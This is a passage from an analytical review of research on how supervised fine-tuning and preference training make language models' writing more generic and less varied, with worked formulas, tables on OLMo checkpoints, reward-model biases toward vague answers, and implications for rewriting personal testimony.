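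Preference training looks for a model π that earns high rewards without moving too far from its starting point, π_ref. The usual objective is to maximise:

(average reward) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the new model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

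Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into the average of:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

This equals −β log[π(y | x)/(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]. Dividing π_ref exp(r/β) by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives a probability distribution, π_opt. The objective is then β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π_opt:

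π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The last step is to insert the biased reward. Since exp(α log π_ref/β) equals π_ref^(α/β), the familiarity bonus becomes an extra power of π_ref. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally good responses, relative probabilities depend only on π_ref raised to a power. If α/β is 1, the exponent is 2, and a joke that the base model produces three times as often as another becomes nine times as common as the other. With a large enough exponent, the model produces the most common joke almost every time. In one of the paper's examples, five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke about a flat tyre.

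The formula describes the best possible model under the objective. Real training may stop well short of it, so the result is a better guide to the direction in which training shifts the model than to the model's exact probabilities.

### Evidence of the bias in preference data

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating when it was much more probable than the other response than when it was much less probable. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness,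 the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

Equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a rambling one, even if the judge has no preference for familiar text. The estimates may therefore include differences in quality that the correctness ratings do not measure.

The researchers also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. One dataset, TL;DR, contains human choices between summaries, which makes it the closest to condensing testimony. But most of the datasets had no separate ratings of correctness, and an accurate summary should be fairly probable given its source, so the result could partly reflect judges choosing accurate summaries.

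The HelpSteer estimates of α also need to be scaled down before they are used in the theory, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the theory applies the bias to the log-probability of a whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. With these values, α/β is between about 0.06 and 0.57, and the exponent is between 1.06 and 1.57. Inserting 0.57 directly would give exponents from 6.7 to 58. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the pull towards typical text is moderate for short responses and weaker for long ones.

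### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes the prompt and needs no further training. The user requests five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. A collapsed model responds to a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but it responds to a request for a set with probabilities with its most typical set, which can contain quite different jokes.

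In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes on a four-point scale, the average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for requests for a list of jokes, and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. Most of the improvement therefore came from requesting several jokes together.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities when the prompt asked for a plain list and 87.2 percent when it also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, coverage was slightly higher when the prompt asked for probabilities, at 93.8 percent compared with 92.4 percent.

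These results suggest that trained models retain information about the variety they fail to produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap. When asked to choose evenly among several options, models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls, although they could describe the even distribution correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the diversity of poems from one model family, Tulu 3, through its training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 percent. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30 percent, and the model retained 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 23.8 percent for direct requests. But about 70 percent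 of the drop under direct requests came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, so a bias in the preference data doesn't explain that part.

The experiments did not include rewriting. Five rewrites of the flood account might include one that keeps the goat, but the writer would still have to find it by comparing each version with the original. The recommended prompt can also request responses to which the model assigns a low probability. This is harmless in fiction, but an improbable rewrite of testimony might replace the real unusual detail with an invented one.

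### When the prompt contains the account

The formula measures familiarity by the probability of a response *given the prompt*. A request for a joke about coffee contains little information, so a joke that is probable after the request is usually also familiar in general. In rewriting, the prompt contains the whole account, so a response's probability given the prompt can differ greatly from its general familiarity. For example, "The neighbour's goat spent the night on our stairs" is a rare sentence, but it is fairly probable when the source in the prompt contains it.

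As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two rewrites of the flood account differ only in whether they keep the eleven payments, and judges consider them equally good. Given the account, the base model is four times as likely to produce the rewrite that keeps the payments. The ratio α/β is 0.5, near the upper end of the rough range above.

If judges respond to familiarity given the source, the exponent is 1.5. Preference training then raises the odds of keeping the detail from 4:1 to 8:1 (4^1.5 = 8).

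If judges respond to the rewrite as if they had never seen the source, the bonus is α log q(y), where q(y) is the probability of the rewrite without the account. The formula then changes to:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × q(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose that, without the source, the version with the eleven payments is 10,000 times less likely than the generic one. The bias divides its odds by 10,000^0.5, or 100, so odds of 4 to 1 in its favour become 25 to 1 against.

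| Model | Odds of keeping the detail | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| After training, familiarity judged given the source | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| After training, familiarity judged without the source | 1 to 25 | 4% |

When judges ignore the source, the model is more likely to drop the detail than keep it once the detail's wording is more than 16 times rarer than the alternative. Unusual details could easily pass that threshold, because each unexpected word makes a sentence rarer.

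Zhang and colleagues' equation describes the case in which the detail becomes safer. The psychology they cite fits the other case better, because what readers find familiar depends on everything they have read and heard, not just the document in front of them. Their data can't distinguish the two cases, because a response may be probable both with and without its prompt. A better test would take pairs of rewrites, compute the probability of each with and without the prompt, and check which probability predicts the judges' choices.

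Both calculations assume that judges consider the two rewrites equally good. If judges notice that the payments are missing and mind, r_true is higher for the fuller version. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.32 brings odds of 1 to 25 back to even. We would expect a difference of that size if 58 percent of judges preferred the fuller version when both wordings were equally familiar. Even a modest preference for keeping details could therefore cancel a strong pull towards the generic, if judges check for missing details.

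### Whether judges use the source

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of how people evaluate summaries, gives some reason to doubt that raters check summaries carefully against the source. Crowdworkers rated news summaries from twelve systems under two conditions. In one, they rated how much they liked each summary without seeing the article. In the other, they had the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. The systems' average scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.926.

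The researchers then compared the scores that four raters gave with and without the article. On average, a rater's scores with the article correlated at 0.404 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.188 with other raters' scores for the same task. The raters seem to have relied heavily on what they liked in a summary, regardless of the article.

Ratings also rose strongly with length, with correlations of 0.833 without the article and 0.875 with it, so the result doesn't mean that raters liked short, generic summaries. A preference for length could protect details, since a longer summary has room for more of them, but it could also reward padding. The study used news articles and older systems, and raters may read a personal account more attentively.

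Reward models seem to take some account of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how far the scores of responses fell when they were paired with the wrong prompts. But this doesn't test for lost detail, because a rewrite that leaves out the goat from a flood story still matches a request to rewrite a flood story. A test for lost detail would have to score two rewrites that differ by one detail, then remove that detail from the source and score them again.

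Other research suggests that model judges have a similar bias. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that these judges give higher scores to text to which they assign a higher probability. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on responses to 977 prompts and found that they slightly favoured the outputs of the models they were built from. Neither finding shows what happens when the most familiar wording conflicts with a source.

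Some judges may favour specific details. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "concreteness" as a known bias, defined as a preference for answers with specific details, such as numbers and technical terms, even over better answers. A judge with this bias might reward a rewrite for keeping the number eleven, but it might also reward one for inventing a number. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), however, measured a bias in reward models towards vague answers. Whether a judge favours specific or vague answers probably depends on the judge and the task, and the theory alone can't determine which.

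### How training magnifies a majority taste

Slocum and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on familiarity. It starts from disagreement among judges. Suppose a share *p* of them prefers one response to another. The standard reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, represents this as a reward difference of log[p/(1 − p)]. Inserting that difference into the formula for the optimum multiplies the base model's odds by:

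[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

If 80 percent of judges prefer the first response and β is 0.1, the factor is 4^10, or about a million. A model that was equally likely to give either response before training would then give the majority's choice 99.9999 percent of the time. Even a 55 to 45 split gives a factor of about 7.4, so the model would give the majority's choice 88 percent of the time.

Slocum and colleagues apply this to synonyms. If people had no preference at all between two words, ideal preference training would leave the base model's odds unchanged, but even a slight preference would make the model use one of them nearly always. This matters for testimony because a narrator's exact word may be one that most people would not have chosen.

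The same arithmetic applies to whole details. If 60 percent of judges preferred a flood account without the boatman's "No saucepans", the optimal model at a β of 0.1 would omit his words about 98 percent of the time, again starting from a neutral model. It would keep them equally often if 60 percent preferred the account with them. The calculation shows that training magnifies the majority's preference, but it doesn't show that the majority prefers generic accounts.

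In the worked example about familiarity, with β at 0.1, the odds of keeping the eleven payments fall by a factor of 100 if judges prefer the familiar wording by only 61 to 39. A mild preference for familiar wording could therefore have a large effect at the optimum.

No one collects thousands of judgements about a detail as specific as a saucepan, so a reward model has to generalise from comparisons on other subjects. If the judges in those comparisons usually preferred polished prose with no unresolved details, the assistant may learn to polish testimony too, even though those judges never assessed testimony.

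Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, a change to the training objective. The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its outputs varied, and their method weights these two effects separately. At one setting, ignoring the starting model's influence, an 80 to 20 split among judges produces roughly an 80 to 20 split in the outputs. In their experiments, a compromise between this setting and ordinary training worked best, because too much variety lowered quality.

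More variety would only partly reduce the loss of detail. If 60 percent of judges preferred a rewrite without the boatman's words, a model that matched their split would still drop those words in about 60 percent of rewrites. That is much better than 98 percent, but keeping the narrator's words should not depend on how many judges prefer them. A reward for preserving the source would address the problem more directly.

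### When being vague pays

Penalties for error can also favour general statements, even if no judge likes them better. Suppose a correct detail earns 0.1 points, a wrong one costs 1 point, and leaving the detail out earns nothing. If the model's confidence in the detail is *p*, the expected score for including it is:

0.1p − (1 − p) = 1.1p − 1

This is positive only when *p* is above 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. Below that, a model that maximises its score should leave the detail out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the general rule that if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. A penalty ten times as large as the reward corresponds to a *t* of 10/11.

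The option of making a more general statement raises the threshold further. Suppose "she was still paying for it" earns 0.05 points if correct and the model is 99 percent sure of it. Its expected score is 0.05 × 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.0395. Stating that eleven payments remained has a higher expected score only if the model is more than 94.5 percent sure of the number.

The paper is mainly about the opposite incentive. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess can't score less than "I don't know", and leaving out a doubtful detail earns nothing. Developers who optimise for these benchmarks would encourage models to be too specific rather than too vague.

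A model should rarely need to guess in a rewrite, since it can copy details such as the eleven payments from the source. The penalty matters more if the transcript is poor, if it is unclear who "she" is, or if a detail looks like a mistake, as "No saucepans" might look like a transcription error. A habit of caution learned from factual questions might also carry over to rewriting, though none of these papers tests that.

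Selective abstraction, a method from Goren and colleagues, deliberately makes an answer less specific where the model has low confidence. It splits the answer into separate claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For any claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes increasingly general versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. If the model is unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, it might give only the year.

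One example is a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Removing "very first" would have made the claim true. Across a range of confidence thresholds, the method gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting uncertain claims. The area under the error curve was on average 21 percent smaller for biographies and 13 percent smaller for questions on other subjects. Human and model judges also generally preferred the more cautious answers to the originals.

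Goren and colleagues acknowledge that their method can remove details that users value, and that summarisation would need its own measures of error and retained information. For testimony, the result depends heavily on what the confidence rating measures. If the model rates how likely it is that a goat spent the night on someone's stairs, the goat will score low and may become "an animal". The goat will score as high as an ordinary detail, such as rain, if the model instead rates how certain it is that the narrator mentioned it.

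## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

If preference training pushes models towards typical writing, a model should write more generically after that stage than before it. Studies of finished assistants can't test this. Van Nuenen compared three commercial models, for example, but the results can't show what caused the changes in the narratives. A better test compares checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. OLMo 3's checkpoints are public.

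In most of this research, models continue or invent stories, so they can choose the content. The results are only indirect evidence about how models rewrite an account whose content is already fixed.

### The same stories continued at four stages of training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model continue human-written stories. The first checkpoint is the base model. The others were taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training with DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage of training. Of the stories, 3,023 appeared in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 came from guided writing workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish fiction.

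The researchers cut each story at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each cut. They then compared the continuations with the human authors' endings.

The score for topic movement is the standard deviation of the distances between the embeddings of consecutive sentences, divided by the average distance. A text with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 3 would score about 0.58, while a text with four distances of 1.5 would score 0. A high score means the writer stays on a subject for a while and then changes it abruptly.

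To measure emotion, the researchers used a classifier that gave each sentence one main label. They focused on surprise and curiosity, on conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust), and on neutral sentences. To measure style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content to calculate how widely the continuations of different stories varied. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

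| Measure | Human endings | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

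The base model's topic movement was 8 percent less uneven than that of the human endings. The gap grew to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 22 percent after preference training, and did not change after reinforcement learning. The finished assistant's topic jumps were more alike in size than those in the human endings, though slightly larger on average.

Testimony often changes subject abruptly. The flood account goes straight from the eleven payments to a goat on the stairs. A model that favours even steps from one sentence to the next might drop the goat, but it might also keep the goat and add a linking sentence. The score doesn't distinguish between the two.

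Emotion changed less consistently. The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and supervised fine-tuning removed most of it. Preference training then roughly halved surprise and curiosity, but sadness and fear were slightly more common in the finished assistant's continuations than in the human endings.

Li and colleagues write that all three emotion measures were further from the human level after post-training than in the base model. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the gap grew slightly, from 15.5 percentage points below the human level in the base model to 16.4 above it in the finished assistant. For conflict, the gap shrank from 26.7 points above the human level to 12.3 points below it.

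The effect of preference training is clearer when conflict is added to surprise and curiosity. After supervised fine-tuning, the total was fairly close to the human level in all three collections: 36.6 percent against 41.0 for *The New Yorker*, 24.3 against 26.5 for the workshop stories, and 25.5 against 23.2 for StoryStar. Preference training lowered it to 22.0, 20.3 and 18.4 percent respectively, all below the human level.

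The assistant's continuations also varied less with the source collection. That total differed by up to 17.8 points between the human collections, but by only 3.3 points between the assistant's continuations of them. The assistant's style moved away from that of *The New Yorker* and closer to that of the workshop stories. This resembles the middle register that van Nuenen observed in rewritten narratives, although here the models were inventing text rather than rewriting it.

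In one of the paper's examples, a painter wakes after an uncanny night. In the human version, he smells bacon and realises that Paul must be making breakfast. In the assistant's version, he sits up, "joints creaking", and feels "strangely refreshed". The researchers offer this only as an illustration of the change and did not count specific details in the continuations.

### Separating the prompt from the training

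The base model received only the opening of each story. The other three checkpoints received a chat-formatted instruction to continue the story in the same style and voice, at about a given length, without commentary. A difference between the base model and the first fine-tuned checkpoint could therefore come from the instruction rather than the training.

To check this, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as ordinary text before the story. They recalculated every score on matched stories, so the figures differ slightly from the main results. The table shows how uneven the topic movement was.

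| Version | *The New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human endings | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| Base model, story only | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.109 |
| Base model, with instruction | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.110 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.093 |
| After preference training | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

With the instruction, the base model came very close to the human authors, so the original 8 percent gap is not good evidence that base models are flat. Nearly all the flattening in topic movement happened after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for all of it in the workshop stories and about two-thirds of it in the *New Yorker* and StoryStar continuations, where preference training accounts for the rest.

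Style was much more sensitive to the prompt. On the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone reduced the base model's variation from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.52 and preference training to 0.34. Most of the apparent drop in stylistic variation between the base model and the first fine-tuned checkpoint therefore came from the prompt. In the other two collections, the instruction made little difference.

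Some of the base model's initial variety may also have come from disordered writing. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. The researchers generated text with fairly high randomness, which can make a base model ramble.

The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and preference training avoids these problems, because both checkpoints received the same prompt and produced continuations of similar length. Li and colleagues measured how much style varied across five continuations of the same opening. The variance was 83 percent of the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 37 percent after preference training, and 43 percent after reinforcement learning. This is the study's best evidence that preference training itself narrows what a model writes.

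The results were less striking when the researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In all nine combinations of model and collection, topic movement became more even and the total for conflict, surprise and curiosity fell. But that total ended within about two points of the human level on the *New Yorker* stories and stayed above it in the other two collections, so these models did not become less emotional than people. Style did not narrow consistently either. Llama's continuations of the workshop and StoryStar stories varied more after post-training.

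### How the training data changes the picture

Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 assistant across 15 tasks and found that the amount of variety lost at each training stage differed with the training data. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its supervised fine-tuning data came from two other models. The Instruct version answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources.

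The Think version lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning and only 4 percent more during preference training. The Instruct version lost 38 percent during supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percent during preference training. The two ended up with similar variety, at 34 and 38 percent of the base model's respectively. The comparison is imperfect because supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version began from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint and restored some of the variety already lost.

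When developers applied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers directly to the base model, without the two earlier stages, the resulting models kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average. This kind of training therefore does not have to narrow a model much, although these models performed worse than the finished assistants on many tasks.

Some of the lost variety was undesirable. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, less than 10 percent of the narrowing remained on one programming test, so most of the variety lost there had consisted of mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent remained. There is no single correct way to rewrite a testimony, but a base model can still add unwanted variety by going off topic.

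Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse to human judges who favour familiar text. But Karouzos and colleagues describe the preference data for OLMo 3 Instruct as a mixture of pairs judged by a GPT model and pairs built by delta learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker one's. A human preference for familiar text can't directly cause narrowing that such data produces, though it might have an indirect effect, since people's preferences may have shaped the models that wrote or judged the answers.

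### Base and tuned models on a benchmark of style

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested a wider range of writing, including memoirs and letters. They gave models the first 500 words of texts from a collection of contemporary British English, had the models continue them, and compared the continuations with the rest of the human texts.

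The comparison uses six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 grammatical and lexical features. One runs from involved, conversational writing to dense informational prose. Another runs from references that depend on the situation, such as "here" or "yesterday", to explicit ones. Human writers also change style within a text, so the researchers scaled each model's average shift by the uncertainty in the differences between the two halves of the human texts.

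Most models shifted towards informational prose and explicit reference. Both changes could matter for testimony, since people telling their own story often write as they talk and refer to places and times relative to their own position. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored best overall in English and drifted about as much as the human writers. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also did well, especially on situation-dependent reference, where most of the others failed. The tuned version of Llama failed on some texts, and its continuations of those texts scored almost the same on two of the dimensions, whatever the original style.

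In an example from a memoir, the narrator explains that she used to say "hope so" as a kind of apology in advance. Llama's continuation stays close to her hesitant manner. In GPT-4.5's continuation, hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving". These words are more emphatic than hers and could appear in almost any memoir about hope.

As in the OLMo study, only the tuned models in Milička and colleagues' study received an instruction. They also found that replacing a short instruction with ChatGPT's long standard one changed GPT-3.5's style considerably, so the prompt may explain part of the difference between base and tuned models. They had no intermediate checkpoints, so they couldn't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning. The base models' advantage didn't extend to Czech, because most of them couldn't write coherent Czech.

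### Lighthouses and the search for their source

Another approach is to start with a habit that finished models share and look for its source in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used bare requests such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent. The other eight were the names Mara and Elara and the occupations clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

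Some habits varied by model. Gemini strongly favoured the name Elias, GPT-5.4-Mini favoured Mara, and OLMo favoured Elara. Claude rarely used any of these names but mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models did.

These words are not typical of human fiction. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in 2,700 contemporary novels. The words were also rare in OLMo 3's pre-training data, even in texts that a classifier identified as fiction. Hamilton and Mimno therefore searched the post-training data, where the same classifier found nearly 79,000 stories.

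| Stage of training | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the eleven words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The words were more concentrated in the preference data than in the fine-tuning data, which is consistent with preference training having spread them. But about 70 percent of the stories containing them were in the fine-tuning data. The researchers also counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair. DPO learns from the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers, so if lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would do little to make the model use them more.

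A more direct test would be to request stories from OLMo's intermediate checkpoints and see when the lighthouses appear. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only finished models and do not establish the cause, but they suggest that training might favour these stories because they are safe. Many of the other stories in the post-training data contain adult material or copyrighted characters.

"Elara" occurred 108 times per million words in the post-training stories and about 6,600 times per million, roughly 60 times as often, in the stories OLMo wrote. The typicality argument doesn't obviously predict this increase. According to that argument, preference training strengthens what is already likely under the base model, but words like "Elara" were rare in pre-training. They might still have been fairly likely after a bare request for a story, which the word counts don't measure.

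A model rewriting a flood account has much less room to invent a lighthouse keeper, so the 88.3 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a rewrite would replace a detail. The study is more useful as a warning that a detail typical of a model may be one that people rarely use. An evaluator who looks only for replacements that are common in human accounts could miss such a detail.

### Reward models that prefer vague answers

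Reward models show more directly what preference training encourages, because a developer can use their scores to train an assistant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four open reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness.

To study vagueness, the researchers used 100 questions about research on language technology, most of them written by people. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be vaguer, and then rewrote the vague version to be specific again. The reward models compared the two rewrites, so neither had an advantage just from being revised. In an illustrative example about exercise, the specific answer says that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer makes broad claims, such as that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health".

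Three people also judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority of them on more than half of the vagueness pairs, which is worse than picking at random, and chose the vague answer much more often than people did. When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favoured vague answers more than people did.

The origin of this preference is uncertain. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The reward models relied on the five features much more than human judges did. The researchers suggest that vague statements may escape penalties because they are harder to prove wrong.

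The researchers then took pairs of answers in which neither was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, and retrained the reward models to prefer the other one. Disagreement with people on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. After the researchers did the same for the other four features, average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no change in the reward models' scores on a general benchmark. Disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and for flattery, where the correction went too far. The researchers didn't train an assistant on the corrected scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would write more specifically.

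This result may not apply to testimony. The researchers chose scientific questions because these call for precise answers, and people may value precision less in a personal story. The paper also defines vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, so a reward model might have scored the vague answers higher because they covered more topics. A rewrite that changes "eleven payments" to "still paying" covers no more topics than the original.

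The method of making the pairs would not work for testimony either. GPT-4o could use scientific knowledge from its training to turn a vague scientific answer back into a specific one, but no model could recover the eleven payments from "she was still paying for it". A test would therefore have to use the narrator's own words as the specific version.

### Fine-tuning that restores variety

Training does not always reduce the variety of a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on human survey answers and human-written programs, and the variety of the models' output moved towards the human level, rising where it had been lower and falling where it had been higher.

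For survey answers, their measure comes down to how often two independent answers match. If people split evenly between yes and no, two of their answers match half the time. A model that says yes 90 percent of the time matches itself with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so its ratio to the human figure is 1.64. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's:

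|C(model) − C(human)| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.51. If fine-tuning brings the model to a 60–40 split, the divergence falls to about 0.02, and the difference in matching probability can be at most 0.14. The actual difference is 0.02. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore also learn its variety.

After training on about 3,000 human answers, every model's median ratio was within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. Training on only a small amount of data could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B began near that level, but its answers became less varied until its ratio reached 2.22 on one survey, before recovering. On the programming tasks, all four models ended closer to the human programmers than they began, including two that had started with more variety than the programmers.

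These results contradict the idea that language models are bound to collapse, or that all fine-tuning causes collapse. They are weaker evidence against the concern about preference training, because supervised fine-tuning on human answers trains a model to reproduce the whole range of those answers, whereas preference training trains it to produce the answers that judges like best. Skobelev and colleagues note that when the preference objective favours a narrow set of answers, more preference data won't remove the problem.

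Making a model's output more varied also doesn't restore a particular person's details. A model can match the split of opinion in a survey even if it has no information about what any one respondent said.

### From writing stories to rewriting accounts

None of these studies compared how many details a base model and its post-trained successors keep when rewriting the same first-person account. The story experiments test continuation or invention, where the model is supposed to add new content. The reward-model experiment tests answers to questions. A model could become much more likely to put lighthouses in its stories and still copy "eleven payments" accurately from its prompt.

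Karouzos and colleagues ran the closest tests, in which base and post-trained models summarised the same texts, including news articles and Reddit posts. Preference training reduced the Instruct version's variety most on these tasks and on code-reasoning tests. But the researchers measured how much 16 summaries of one text differed from each other, not which details each summary kept. A model judge strongly preferred the post-trained models' news summaries, so the loss of variety came with better quality by that judge's standards.

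Skobelev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning from human feedback also made summaries of *different* texts more alike. This is more suggestive of lost detail, since summaries of different texts should differ if they keep what is particular to each one. But the summaries could have become more alike only in style, without losing any facts.

A base model is also hard to test on rewriting, because it may continue the account instead of editing it and lose details for that reason alone. Examples of finished rewrites in the prompt could help, but every checkpoint would need the same ones, because a single instruction changed the base model's style considerably in the OLMo experiment. To study only preference training, researchers could leave out the base model and compare the checkpoints immediately before and after DPO, since both can follow a request to rewrite.

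## Studies of people who write with models, and of their readers

Writers can restore details missing from a model's draft or accept the draft as it is, and readers may or may not care about the missing details. In two experiments from 2026, people wrote with a model. The research on readers is mostly older and comes from the psychology of testimony, where experimenters varied the amount of detail by hand.

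### An essay on money and happiness

Besides comparing essay revisions, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a randomised trial. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

The 55 people in the second group varied widely in how much they used the model. The researchers classed 28 as light users, who said the model had generated less than 40 percent of their text and whose chat records confirmed it, and the other 27 as heavy users. Twelve of the 55 refused to have the model generate their essay at all.

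The main results compare the heavy users with the control group. GPT-4o judged whether each essay took a side, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the control essays had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' would have been. The paper gives two different p-values for the result, 0.017 and below 0.036, but it is statistically significant either way.

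Heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues also write that people argued more from personal experience when they wrote without a model. That would be the most important result for testimony, but the paper includes no number for it and is inconsistent about whether it comes from this trial or from the essays on self-driving cars. Pronouns were about half as frequent in heavy users' essays as in the control essays, but this is only weak evidence for the claim about personal experience because the count includes "it" and "they" as well as "I".

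The heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs. Converted to Cohen's *d*, the differences are about 0.5 for creativity and 1.4 for voice. Yet the heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, so a writer's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a text still sounds like the writer. Light users rated their essays similarly to the control group, and their essays were also close to the control essays in meaning.

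The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomised. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt a model's text wholesale.

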